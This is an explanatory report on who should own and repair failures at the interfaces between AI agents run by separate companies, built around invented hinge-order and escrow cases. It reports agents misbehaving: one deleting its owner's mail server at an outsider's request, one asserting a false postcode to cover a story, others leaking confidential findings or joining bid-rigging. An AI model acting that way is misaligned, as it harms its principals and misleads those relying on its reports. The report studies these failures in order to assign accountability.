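# Assigning ownership and repair duties for the interfaces between AI agents

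## What an interface between separately owned agents is, and why its failures lack an owner

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in steps, using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as placing an order, and feeds the results back to it.

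Two agents form a joint system as soon as one can affect what the other does. The channel between them might be a structured message, an email in plain English or a file that both can open. Their *interface* is everything they rely on to work together: the message format, the meaning of its terms, the timing, the permissions and the rules of the exchange. Programmers often use the word for the format alone, but two agents can interpret a correctly formatted message differently. An *interface failure* is a harmful outcome that arises from the way agents connect, even though no agent breached its own specification. When the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation may be able to defend its own conduct while none is responsible for fixing the failure.

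### The "deadline" field

In an invented example, a furniture maker buys hinges from a supplier three days away by lorry. The furniture maker's purchasing agent writes the orders, and the supplier's order agent accepts them and books the shipments. Every order has a "deadline" field, which must hold a date. The purchasing agent's specification defines the deadline as the day by which the goods must arrive, but the order agent's specification defines it as the day by which they must leave the warehouse. The furniture maker wants hinges on 14 March, so its agent enters that date. The supplier's agent ships them on 14 March, as its specification requires, and they arrive on 17 March. The next two orders also arrive three days late.

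Nothing triggers an alert, because 14 March is a valid date and both agents log a completed order. Reid and colleagues call this kind of mismatch semantic divergence, and a field labelled "deadline" is one of their examples. They class the result as a silent failure because each agent acts on its own interpretation. Fixed message formats are among the remedies they favour for misunderstandings between agents, but they concede that a field in a fixed format can still have two meanings.

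The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, within limits that Walmart sets, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard adding an agent on the supplier's side as a near-term extension of a working system.

### Who stands behind the agents

Several organisations may stand behind the hinge orders, and one company can hold more than one of these roles.

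| Party | Role | In the hinge orders |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The furniture maker for one agent, the supplier for the other |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts an agent to use in its own operations | The same two companies |
| Vendor | A company that supplies a model, an agent or a tool | The firm that sold the furniture maker its purchasing agent |
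| Integrator | The party that selects, connects and configures agents or tools from several vendors | A consultancy that linked the two ordering systems |
| Platform operator | The party that runs a shared environment and sets its terms of participation | A marketplace, if the orders pass through one |
| Protocol steward | The body that maintains a communication standard many vendors use | The trade association that publishes the order format |

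Sometimes an *orchestrating agent* does the integrator's work. It picks other agents at run time and delegates tasks to them, so a connection may go live before any person has looked at it. When a vendor runs an agent or its model for a customer, Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as jointly deploying one agent, so a vendor's involvement does not necessarily add another agent.

They also hold that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for it. The hinge orders fully meet that standard, because the furniture maker answers for the purchasing agent and the supplier for the order agent. But the meaning of "deadline" between the two companies is not a property of either agent, so a scheme that assigns responsibility agent by agent will miss it.

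### Cause, blame, payment and repair

Asking who is responsible for the late hinges could mean asking what caused the delay, who is to blame for it, who pays for it, or who must stop it from happening again.

In *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on failures in large organisations, Thompson (2017) starts from the usual test that something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, the late hinges have at least three causes. They would have come on time if the purchasing agent had sent a shipping date, if the order agent had worked back from an arrival date, or if the trade association had defined the word and both companies had followed the definition. The test does not rank these causes, and Thompson notes that singling out one as *the* cause takes a further judgement about what we expect of people in the circumstances.

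Better records would not help much here. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: those that investigators cannot trace because the record has gaps, those with a full record in which the decisive step is hard to spot, and those with no decisive step, where individually reasonable actions combine into harm. The hinge case is the third kind. An engineer with both companies' logs and specifications could explain the delay in five minutes without finding a culprit.

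Blame requires more than causation. According to Thompson, ignorance can excuse a person unless it is negligent, and it is negligent if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Blame can therefore change while the cause stays the same. In the first week, neither company had much reason to suspect that the other read the field differently, but by the tenth late order both did. A consultancy that connects agents for a living has had fair warning since August 2026 at the latest, when the Gradient Institute published a report that included this same field.

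The two companies can settle who pays without deciding what caused a failure or who was to blame. They could agree, for example, that the supplier bears every loss from late delivery, whatever the reason. But payment changes neither agent, so the next hinges will again leave the warehouse on the day they should arrive.

A *repair duty* is an obligation to remove the cause of a failure, as distinct from an obligation to pay for the harm. It can fall on a party that is blameless and owes nothing, such as the trade association. It also needs to fall on somebody in particular, because two repairs that would each work alone can together recreate the mismatch in reverse. Suppose both companies fix the problem on the same weekend without telling each other. The purchasing agent now sends a shipping date, so for hinges wanted on 14 March it enters the 11th. The order agent now treats the deadline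 as an arrival date, so it ships on the 8th, and the hinges arrive on the 11th, three days early.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* explains that legal theory distinguishes retrospective from prospective responsibility. Retrospective responsibility is accountability for what has happened, and is the basis for blame and punishment. Prospective responsibility covers duties to prevent bad outcomes and bring about good ones. A repair duty is prospective. An inquiry into the past can show whoever holds the duty what to fix, but it does not by itself assign the duty to anyone.

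### A duty that need not rest on fault

In *Distributing Responsibilities*, the political philosopher David Miller (2001) calls the general idea remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right that falls on particular parties rather than equally on everyone. His concern is suffering and deprivation. In a passage that the philosopher Thom Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue, and concludes that we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. So he starts from the need for a remedy and then looks for a suitable party. An investigator who started from fault would find no offender in the case of the hinge orders and give up.

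A party is suitable because of some connection to the problem, and fault is only one possible connection. Blomfield (2023), writing about climate change, mentions moral responsibility for the problem, a causal contribution to it, and benefit from its creation. Miller's later version has six equally weighted factors, which Dzah lists in a thesis on the theory: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility (roughly, having to bear the results of one's own choices even without blame), capacity, community and benefit. In the hinge case, these factors point to different parties. Both companies contributed causally, whoever can edit an agent or the order format has capacity, and a marketplace that earns a fee on each order has benefited. The theory therefore makes it likely that some party qualifies, but it is much less clear which one. The criteria for picking an owner are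 a separate problem.

Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may let states that caused the harm, and are morally responsible for it, escape the duty to remedy it. This worry is weaker for interfaces, provided that the four questions stay apart: a careless supplier can still take the blame and pay while somebody else corrects the order format. His other complaint is harder to shrug off. No international mechanism ensures that the states with the duty actually help, and a purely moral duty to repair would do equally little for the furniture maker. Companies do at least have contracts and courts. (It should also be said that late hinges are not a humanitarian emergency. Miller's separation of duty from fault carries over to commerce, but most of his urgency does not.)

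Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, argues that when people owe reparation without being at fault, the duty typically extends an earlier responsibility for making things go well in the same area, and that people have this earlier responsibility largely because others count on them. This explains fairly well why nobody is responsible for repairing interfaces. The furniture maker counts on the supplier to ship and the supplier counts on the furniture maker to order, but neither counts on anyone to make sure they both mean the same thing by "deadline", so there is no earlier responsibility for a repair duty to extend. The obvious remedy is to create one by naming an *interface owner*, a party responsible in advance for keeping the interface working and getting its failures repaired.

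### How the duty gets lost among many hands

Without an owner, the duty tends to disappear. Thompson and others call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute, in so many ways, to what an organisation does that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. *The Problem of Many Hands*, a teaching example from TU Delft, has the same structure as the hinge orders. One person studies a new fire-resistant material in a laboratory, another designs firefighters' outfits from it, a third runs the fire brigade and hired the designer, and a fourth washes the outfits. The material becomes carcinogenic when it touches washing powder. Each of the four did a normal job, but none of them was responsible for the combination that caused the danger.

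*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, defines the problem more strictly, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, as one where the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals can. Interface failures are arguably worse. A fire brigade has a director and a budget, so there is at least someone to complain to, but the furniture maker, the supplier, their vendors and the trade association do not form a collective in any useful sense.

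Thompson also describes how people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those who had the power may not have known about it, though they usually should have. In the hinge case, the furniture maker's workshop notices the delays first but cannot change the supplier's agent. The supplier could change its agent the same day, but its records show that every order shipped on time. Each principal can sincerely say that its agent acted correctly, and Reid and colleagues warn that such symmetrical claims can block recovery.

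Responsibility is hard to assign even when an agent plainly does something destructive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and let researchers interact with them. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The fault could lie with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, or the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues leave the question open, and add that accountability becomes even more diffuse when one agent's action triggers another's.

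Thompson proposes designating particular people in advance as overseers, to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even if the disaster was the work of many hands. He wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge comes from insiders. He also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many.

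### Who is able to act

Someone with authority must appoint an overseer, and two trading companies may have no such authority in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two of the agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If the furniture maker owned the supplier, a single manager could pick a meaning for "deadline" and have both agents changed on the same day. Reid and colleagues give a similar example from business travel. An office assistant sends a booking agent a plain-text request for a trip to Sydney, the booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that usually hold, and the traveller gets a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The company can fix this alone by replacing the free text with a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, and by having the booking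 agent stop and ask when a field is empty.

Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, even a team, so two divisions of one firm may fall outside this setting. A company that built its ordering system for human suppliers can also leave the setting without noticing, if one of those suppliers starts using an agent. The report says that an organisation enters the other settings through its own deployment decisions. This seems incomplete, because a supplier's decision can put it there too.

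Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which the participants may have agreed themselves or a mediating party such as a marketplace may have set. Each organisation can change its own agent but has no control over anyone else's, and usually cannot look inside it. The shared framework provides another way to make repairs, since the participants can agree on what "deadline" means and whoever runs the common infrastructure can enforce a message format. As Reid and colleagues point out, international aviation works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both sides follow a common framework. The power to repair is divided among the parties, so a marketplace can rename the field "arrival date" for every trader on it but cannot make the supplier's agent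 allow three days for the lorry.

In *open environments*, agents have no common authority. The furniture maker's agent might find a new hinge supplier through a public registry, sharing only a public order format with it. The furniture maker can still restrict its own agent, for instance by having it refuse any order without a confirmed arrival date. It can also adopt voluntary standards and deal only with others who have adopted them. The protocol steward can publish a definition of "deadline" but cannot compel anyone to use it. According to Reid and colleagues, agents in open environments can no longer distinguish a failure of coordination from hostile behaviour. A supplier that keeps shipping late can always claim that it read the deadline field differently, and the furniture maker has no shared forum in which to test that claim.

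## Turning a diagnosis into a list of possible repairs

An *interface diagnosis* is a finding that locates the cause of a failure in an interface and not in one agent. "The two agents read the deadline differently" is an example. It is true of the hinge orders, but it doesn't give anyone a task. Five steps lead from there to a list of parties and the things each could change:

1. Join the records from both sides, so that each message sits next to what the sender did before it and what the receiver did after it.
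2. Compare each agent's conduct with its own specification. If an agent breached its specification, the failure is an ordinary defect, and that agent's owner should fix it.
3. List every change that would have prevented the failure, including changes to things that neither side owns.
4. Name the party that controls each change.
5. Re-run the case with each change in place and see which ones work.

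For the hinge orders, an engineer with access to both companies could do the first four steps in an afternoon. The fifth is harder because both companies' agents have to run together again. The list of possible repairs has three entries: a change to the purchasing agent, a change to the order agent, and a definition from the trade association that both companies follow. Deciding which party on the list should act is a separate matter.

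### How agents with different principals fail

Much of the evidence on what belongs in a list of possible repairs comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce-led study of more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different principals. Each agent ran in its own sealed container with private documents, tools and credentials, and a written brief told it whom it worked for. Agents could look each other up in a directory and exchange messages, but they could not open each other's files. They were commercial products (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) running recent models.

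The runs cover 488 scenarios in eight families. The principals share a goal in four of the families: legal work, customer records, risk management, and a data team that keeps gaining new agents. In software engineering and security incidents, the principals share a task but have different incentives. In commerce and contract negotiation, their interests conflict. Legal work accounts for 224 of the scenarios, nearly half.

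Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the runs at three levels. The first is what the environment recorded, such as tool calls and changes to files. The second is whether the finished product was correct, and the third is how each agent behaved towards the others, judged by whether it served its own principal's interests. A run can score well on one level and badly on another. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed a matching $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had told the client's agent the vendor's confidential findings about why maintenance work had overrun. A company that monitored only outcomes would not have investigated this run.

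From the traces the team derived 20 failure modes in four groups:

- *Discovery and delegation*: for example, a lead agent never contacts a listed peer that holds a document the task needs.
- *Grounding and consistency*: an agent files its work before a peer has replied, or two parties file records that disagree where the rules require them to match.
- *Verification*: an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and carries on regardless.
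- *Conduct and fidelity*: an agent leaks private information, colludes with competitors, or follows a private instruction in the face of the evidence.

Not all of these are interface failures. A buyer's agent that joins a bid-rigging scheme has probably breached its own specification, so the second step of the procedure would send the case back to the agent's owner. Mismatched filings are much closer to an interface failure, since each agent may have filed exactly what its principal wanted.

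The most striking finding is about verification. The team found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test a factual claim by another agent. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they never fetched a document or queried a database again to see whether a peer had told the truth. One lead agent accepted passages that its peers had quoted from news sites and congratulated them on "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. (The quotations happened to be genuine.)

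Agents did run checks when the procedure required them. In a software-release scenario, one agent had to test another's model file numerically before approving it. The first version failed, and the release went ahead only after later rounds showed no difference. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol or mechanism does the checking.

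"Never" may be too strong, because the team tagged the 2,500 runs automatically, verified the consequential tags by hand, and concedes that it may have missed things. It also makes claims about which failures occur, not how often. Still, anyone drawing up a list of repairs should assume that agents will believe each other by default. Re-checking would not have helped with the hinges, though, because nobody made a false claim about them, and 14 March really was the date on the order.

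### From layers to parties

For each failure mode, Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest the layer of the system where a repair would help most directly. The layers are mainly the model, the harness, the protocol and the mechanism, though the sandbox that confines an agent appears once. They do not match these layers to companies, so the last column below does, using the roles from the hinge orders.

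| Layer | What it covers | A failure mode the study links to it | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model | An agent asks a peer for information and then fails to use the answer | The vendor that trains the model; a deployer can only instruct it or replace it |
| Harness | The software that runs the model and gives it tools | An agent concludes that it has no web access because one of its tools is blocked | The vendor of the agent, or a deployer or integrator that built its own |
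| Protocol | The format of messages and the rules for exchanging them | Two parties file records that disagree | The protocol steward, or the two companies if the format is private |
| Mechanism | The rules of the transaction, such as an auction or an escrow service | An agent files what its private instructions demand after contrary evidence arrives | The platform operator, or the parties to the contract if there is no platform |

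These links are suggestions, because the study did not repair a layer and re-run the scenario to see whether the failure went away. It did replace the standard messaging protocol with a direct relay, but this made no systematic difference to the outcomes, so a new channel looks like a poor repair. The team instead recommends adding structured fields to messages for an agent's capabilities, the source of a claim and the limits on disclosure.

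The model is a suggested layer for at least twelve of the twenty modes. This is inconvenient for two trading companies, because the model's vendor is not part of their dispute and may have no contract with one of them. However, at least nine modes have two suggested layers, so the companies can often ask someone else for a repair. When an agent fails to re-check a claim, for instance, the suggested layers are the model and the mechanism, so a marketplace that cannot retrain the model can still require a check before payment.

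### The $428 escrow dispute

In one of the commerce runs, a fictional marketplace held a buyer's $428 in escrow until it was satisfied about delivery. The buyer, the seller and the marketplace each had an agent. The buyer's agent asked for a refund and gave a tracking number. According to the carrier, that parcel had gone to the wrong address and was being returned to the sender. The seller's agent gave a different tracking number and said that the parcel had been delivered and that its destination postcode matched the listing.

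The marketplace's agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed, so its policy ruled out paying the seller. The policy allowed a refund only if the seller's destination postcode differed from the one on the order, 94110, and the seller's agent had just said that they matched. The marketplace's agent therefore held the money. But the seller's own filed record gave the postcode as 10001.

Joining the records reveals the contradiction, which is not visible in the messages alone. The repair also depends on the order of events. If the seller filed its record only after the marketplace's agent had decided, a rule requiring the agent to read the record would also need to make it wait. Shekkizhar and colleagues treat the decisive discrepancy as available to the marketplace's agent when it decided.

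The second step is awkward. The study describes the seller's agent as "covering", its label for agents that protect a false story, so this agent may have done just what the seller specified. The marketplace's agent applied its policy to a claim that it had not checked. If its specification required it to read the filed record, it breached that specification and the marketplace has an ordinary defect to fix. If it only had to apply the policy, it complied, and the fault lies in a rule of the exchange that takes a fact from the party with the most to gain by misreporting it. The study classes the run as a verification failure by the marketplace's agent. The list of possible repairs is the same on either view:

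| Change | Who controls it | Would it be enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the seller's postcode from the filed record or from the carrier, never from a message | Marketplace, as platform operator | Yes, if the record exists before the decision |
| Report the postcode that is in the record | Seller | Yes |
| Ask the marketplace to look up both tracking numbers with the carrier | Buyer | Only if the marketplace agrees to do so |
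| Train the model to check a peer's claim before relying on it | Model vendor | Probably, if the agent can open the record |
| Add a message field for the source of each claim | Protocol steward | No; the marketplace must also reject claims without a source |

The seller's change would be the easiest, but the seller has the least reason to make it. The marketplace can act alone, and its existing policy would have produced the refund if its agent had used the right postcode.

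A cruder repair is to refund the buyer whenever the tracking numbers differ. That would have fixed this case, but it would also refund any buyer who copied a number wrongly, so the marketplace should re-run both this dispute and disputes that ended correctly. The study did not re-run the dispute with any of these changes, so the last column of the table is based on reasoning, not test results.

### Records that stop at the company border

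The researchers could compare the seller's message with the seller's record because they owned every container. Two companies usually can't do this. Reid and colleagues call this a *broken attribution chain*, in which each company logs its own agent's activity but nobody can join the records across the boundary. They propose three pieces of shared infrastructure.

The first repair is a shared identity system, which links every agent to a principal that any counterparty can verify. Reid and colleagues want identities for individual running copies of an agent as well as for products, since two copies of the same agent may do different things. A company can easily defeat this by letting several agents log in through one account, and the identities are difficult to recover afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a technique that embeds signals in agents' output so that an auditor can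 tell which agent wrote what. It reports that, without any identifiers, the technique identified the agent in only 21% to 24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives.

The second piece is signed log segments. Each company records what its own agents did and attaches a cryptographic signature that only it can produce but anyone can verify. According to Reid and colleagues, the signature commits the company to its account, though it does not prove that the recorded actions took place. The supplier therefore could not quietly produce a different version after the furniture maker complained.

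The third piece is a shared log in which participants can detect tampering. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes one design for the underlying logs. Each entry records the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a *hash* of the tool's inputs, a short fingerprint that changes if the inputs change. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so editing an entry later or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain.

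A company that holds its own signing key could in principle rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) addresses this by periodically lodging a fingerprint of the log on a blockchain, outside the company's control. It also lets a company disclose one event without opening the rest of its log, which should make disclosure easier to agree to. (Some logging is already compulsory: Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, though not in tamper-evident form.)

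Hashes protect confidential data, but they provide little evidence for diagnosing an interface. In the hinge case, both companies would hold matching hashes of an order dated 14 March, and the shared log would show no problem. The two specifications differed, so the companies also need to keep dated versions of them and be ready to show each other the relevant lines.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a fuller list of what to log: the purpose of an action, the authority behind it, the inputs and outputs of tools, the chain of delegation at that moment, any approval decisions, and links from information to the later decisions it fed into. These links take the most resources to record and search at scale. An investigator in the escrow case would want them most, because they would show that the refund decision was based on a message and not on a record.

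Finally, the two sets of records need to refer to each other. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that when one company's agent delegates to another's, both audit systems have to produce consistent records of the delegation and its scope, and that no standard for this is widely adopted yet. Two companies that trade regularly can partly link their records by putting the same order number in both logs. Companies that don't know each other in an open network have no such arrangement, and no central operator holds the logs for them.

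### Testing a diagnosis by re-running the case

Even with a complete log, the cause of a failure can remain unclear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 53.5% of cases, the best automated method picked the agent that human experts held responsible, but it found the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Better models will help, but sometimes there is no good answer to the question of which agent was responsible. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 cases from the same line of research and judged the official answer uncertain in 14. In five of those, the difficulty was coordination between agents. For example, an orchestrating agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

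DoVer replaces that question with an experiment. It uses a language model to propose where a run went wrong, edits the orchestrating agent's plan or message at that point, and reruns the system from there three times. It classes the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but get hardly any closer to the goal. Partial progress has its own category. All other results are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction.

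On one set of 99 attempts, 16 hypotheses were validated, 21 were refuted and 57 were inconclusive. Across all the datasets, the edits rescued between 18% and 49% of failed attempts. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, as one would expect if the fault lay in an interface.

A successful re-run can be luck, because language models do not behave identically each time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks and ran the tasks again without repairing anything. The same failure recurred in only 68% of the runs. To reduce this variation, they record every exchange with a model or a tool, replay the recorded results up to the point of the repair, and only then let the system run freely. With this method, unrepaired failures recurred 81% of the time, so a successful re-run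 can still be luck.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the luck. They restore the situation just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

effect of the repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If a new action succeeds four times in five and the original succeeds one time in five, the new action raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, not 80. The escrow marketplace could make the same comparison by re-running the dispute equally often under its old and new rules.

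When agents have separate owners, a company needs to test a repair on its counterparty's actual agent rather than on a copy it built itself. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured the effect of substituting one model for another in such tests. They took failed runs of a small model and chose repairs by seeing which ones worked for a larger model from the same family. In a simulated household, the small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower with those repairs than with repairs chosen from its own re-runs. Twenty re-runs per repair with the larger model were no more useful than two with the small one. When repairs were chosen using a later version of the small model that had received extra training, the small model's chance of success was 55 to 60 points lower than with repairs chosen from its own re-runs.

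These were single agents doing simple tasks, and in one customer-service test the loss was only 3 points. But the lesson probably carries over to the furniture maker, so it should test its new date field against the supplier's actual agent, and again after the supplier's vendor updates the model. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments in which each participant enters its own agent. Where none exists, they accept simulated counterparties as a less valid fallback.

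Restoring the earlier situation is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Each copy's hash matched the original's, but when the tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed every difference.

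The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but it did not involve a language model, so their practical effect is unknown. Two companies that restore a disputed run should still replay it unchanged first and compare the replay with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who also work at Salesforce, argue more broadly that someone who assigns a label by reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. This objection applies to their colleagues' taxonomy.

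Testing changes one at a time can also miss repairs. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, distinguish failures that either of two repairs would fix from failures that need both. Their method replays each change alone, then tests only pairs in which neither change worked alone, and returns every minimal set that restores success. On 90 artificial cases, it found the complete list every time, with fewer than half the replays of an exhaustive search. Testing single changes found none of the repairs that needed two. In the escrow case, the source field is one of two changes needed together, so testing it alone would wrongly remove the protocol steward from the list.

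However, the method skips any pair of changes in which at least one already works alone. For the hinges, it would correctly list the two companies' repairs as alternatives but never test them together, so it would miss that using both makes the hinges arrive three days early. Companies should test the combination of repairs they plan to install.

None of these experiments involved agents controlled by separate companies, and some real cases can't be replayed, such as an order of hinges that has already shipped. For tasks it cannot rerun, such as web browsing, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model predict whether a repair would have worked. Such a prediction helps order the list of repairs, but it is still a guess about the question in dispute.

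### Gaps in the log and causes that nobody can change

The procedure can produce a wrong list when records are missing. Suppose the hinges arrive late, and the supplier's log has a gap around the time its agent received the order. Both companies insist that their agents behaved correctly, and an investigator with no other evidence writes "miscommunication between agents". But the order agent may have crashed and skipped a step, which would be an ordinary defect on the supplier's side. Reid and colleagues distinguish an incomplete record from a failure with no decisive step, which matters here because the two look alike from outside but need different repairs.

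Gaps in the evidence can make a diagnosis incomplete or wrong. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links between events from their method, its rate of finding the complete list of repairs fell from 100% to 55%. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that gaps in the environment's logs could make an agent appear to have fabricated something when its work was correct. They also warn that an outside observer without those logs cannot tell an honest mistake about a missing document from a deliberate lie.

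A diagnosis of an interface fault should rest on positive evidence that each agent met its specification. If that evidence is missing, the finding is "undetermined", and the first thing to repair is the logging, which has an owner even if the interface does not.

The other error is to stop at a cause that nobody can change. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes investigations that pass from one correctly working component to the next and never reach a person who understood the decision. The human reviewer relied on automated tests, the tests relied on an agent's report that it had finished, and the orchestrating agent checked only that the steps were complete. Explanations such as "language is ambiguous" and "models are unpredictable" also identify nothing that anyone can change.

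A search for repairs can miss the right one if it tests changes to only part of the system. DoVer edits only the orchestrating agent's plans and messages, so it cannot repair a fault inside another agent. In one inconclusive case, it told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent scrolled down only one screen. Ma and colleagues investigated why the agent had not followed the instruction and found that it had no tool for jumping to the bottom and could not process PDF files. After they added the tool and fixed the PDF handling, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. The repair was the responsibility of whoever maintained the browsing agent, and editing messages alone would not have identified them.

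When a cause has no owner, the investigator should ask what would have prevented the harm even with that cause present. Nobody can make the lorry finish a three-day journey in one day, but the supplier can have its agent allow for the travel time.

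## Choosing the party that owns the interface

Any party named in the list of possible repairs for the late hinges could own the interface, and so could a marketplace if the orders pass through one. The owner has to notice when the interface is failing, choose a repair and get it made, though it need not make the repair itself. It therefore needs either control of the relevant software or a right to make demands on whoever controls it.

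### Criteria for an owner

Choosing an owner starts with who controls the cause of a problem, because only a party that can change the cause can repair it. Control alone rarely identifies a single owner, though. Both companies control a cause of the late hinges, and either could fix the problem without the other.

When other considerations don't settle which party should own an interface, cost can. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a test for cases in which a court makes somebody pay for an accident without finding them careless. Under the usual test for carelessness, named after Judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm from the accident multiplied by its probability. Under the proposed test, the court asks only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff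 call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The test suits interfaces because it gives an answer even when both sides behaved reasonably.

The party best placed to compare the costs may not be the one best placed to act, and Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that a court must then weigh one advantage against the other. In the hinge orders, for example, the furniture maker knows what a late delivery costs, while the supplier knows what it would cost to change the order agent and can make the change.

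Calabresi and Hirschoff also explain why a warning often fails to shift responsibility. In their example, a product causes a tiny fraction of its users to lose a leg. A user who reads the warning still can't tell whether he is one of them, but the manufacturer can develop a test to identify them or a safer product. Likewise, a marketplace that posts a notice that its "deadline" field is ambiguous doesn't shift responsibility to its traders unless they have a practical way to find out how each counterparty interprets the field.

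A good owner can pay for a failure as well as prevent it. This matters for liability, which Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes one of three principles that new legal infrastructure should support. He doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale. A consultancy with $50,000 in the bank may be excellent at preventing failures, but it can lose no more than $50,000, so the risk of a larger loss gives it no more reason to take care.

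*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that act through a user's account on somebody else's platform. It divides duties between the agent's provider and the host platform on the principle that responsibility belongs to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Monitoring is a useful addition to the criteria because a party that never sees an interface fail will not repair it. In the paper's model, the provider invests in making its agent work and comply on a particular platform, and the platform invests in authentication, fraud prevention and stability. A similar division for the hinges would make the furniture maker's vendor responsible for an agent that enters the wrong date, and the marketplace responsible for a form on which the right date can be read in two ways.

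When these criteria conflict, control and total cost should usually count for more than visibility and ability to pay. A counterparty can report failures that the owner doesn't see, and an insurer can cover losses that the owner can't pay. It's much harder to give an owner control of another company's software.

### The candidates

The *sender's side*, here the furniture maker, knows what it meant by the message. It can change what its agent writes, or have the agent refuse any order without a confirmed arrival date. In this case it also sees the harm, which a sender often doesn't. It is the wrong choice when the repair depends on facts that only the receiver has, such as how long the lorry takes this week, and a poor one when a hundred suppliers each read the field differently.

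The *receiver's side*, here the supplier, knows how its agent interpreted the message and can change that interpretation the same day. It also knows its transit times. But it doesn't see when a delivery goes wrong, so it makes a poor owner unless the furniture maker has to report late arrivals. It is also the wrong choice if its customers mean different things by a deadline. If another customer's agent already enters shipping dates and the supplier starts treating every deadline as an arrival date, that customer's hinges will arrive three days early.

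An *integrator* may be the only party that ever reads both specifications. It can add a small translation step between the agents that subtracts the travel time, without changing either agent. But many integrators leave when the job is finished, regardless of how a court might later judge their liability. An integrator without a maintenance contract sees neither the live orders nor the vendors' updates, so it shouldn't own an interface that will keep changing.

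The *deployer of an orchestrating agent* can see which agent its orchestrator picked and what the orchestrator requested. It can change the selection rule or the instructions, and it can stop using an agent that keeps causing trouble. It can't repair the agents it picks, and it may see nothing when two of them communicate directly. But when agents meet only once, through a public registry, this deployer may be the only party that stays involved long enough to learn from a failure.

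A *platform operator* sees many pairs of traders, so it can notice that deliveries are three days late across the marketplace, even if each pair blames its own delay on bad luck. It can also redefine a field for everyone or require a confirmation before payment. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a platform's choice to let agents interact without restriction or moderation as a safety design decision, open to the same duty-of-care analysis as a developer's choice to leave out content filters. On that view, an operator can't avoid ownership by having no rules.

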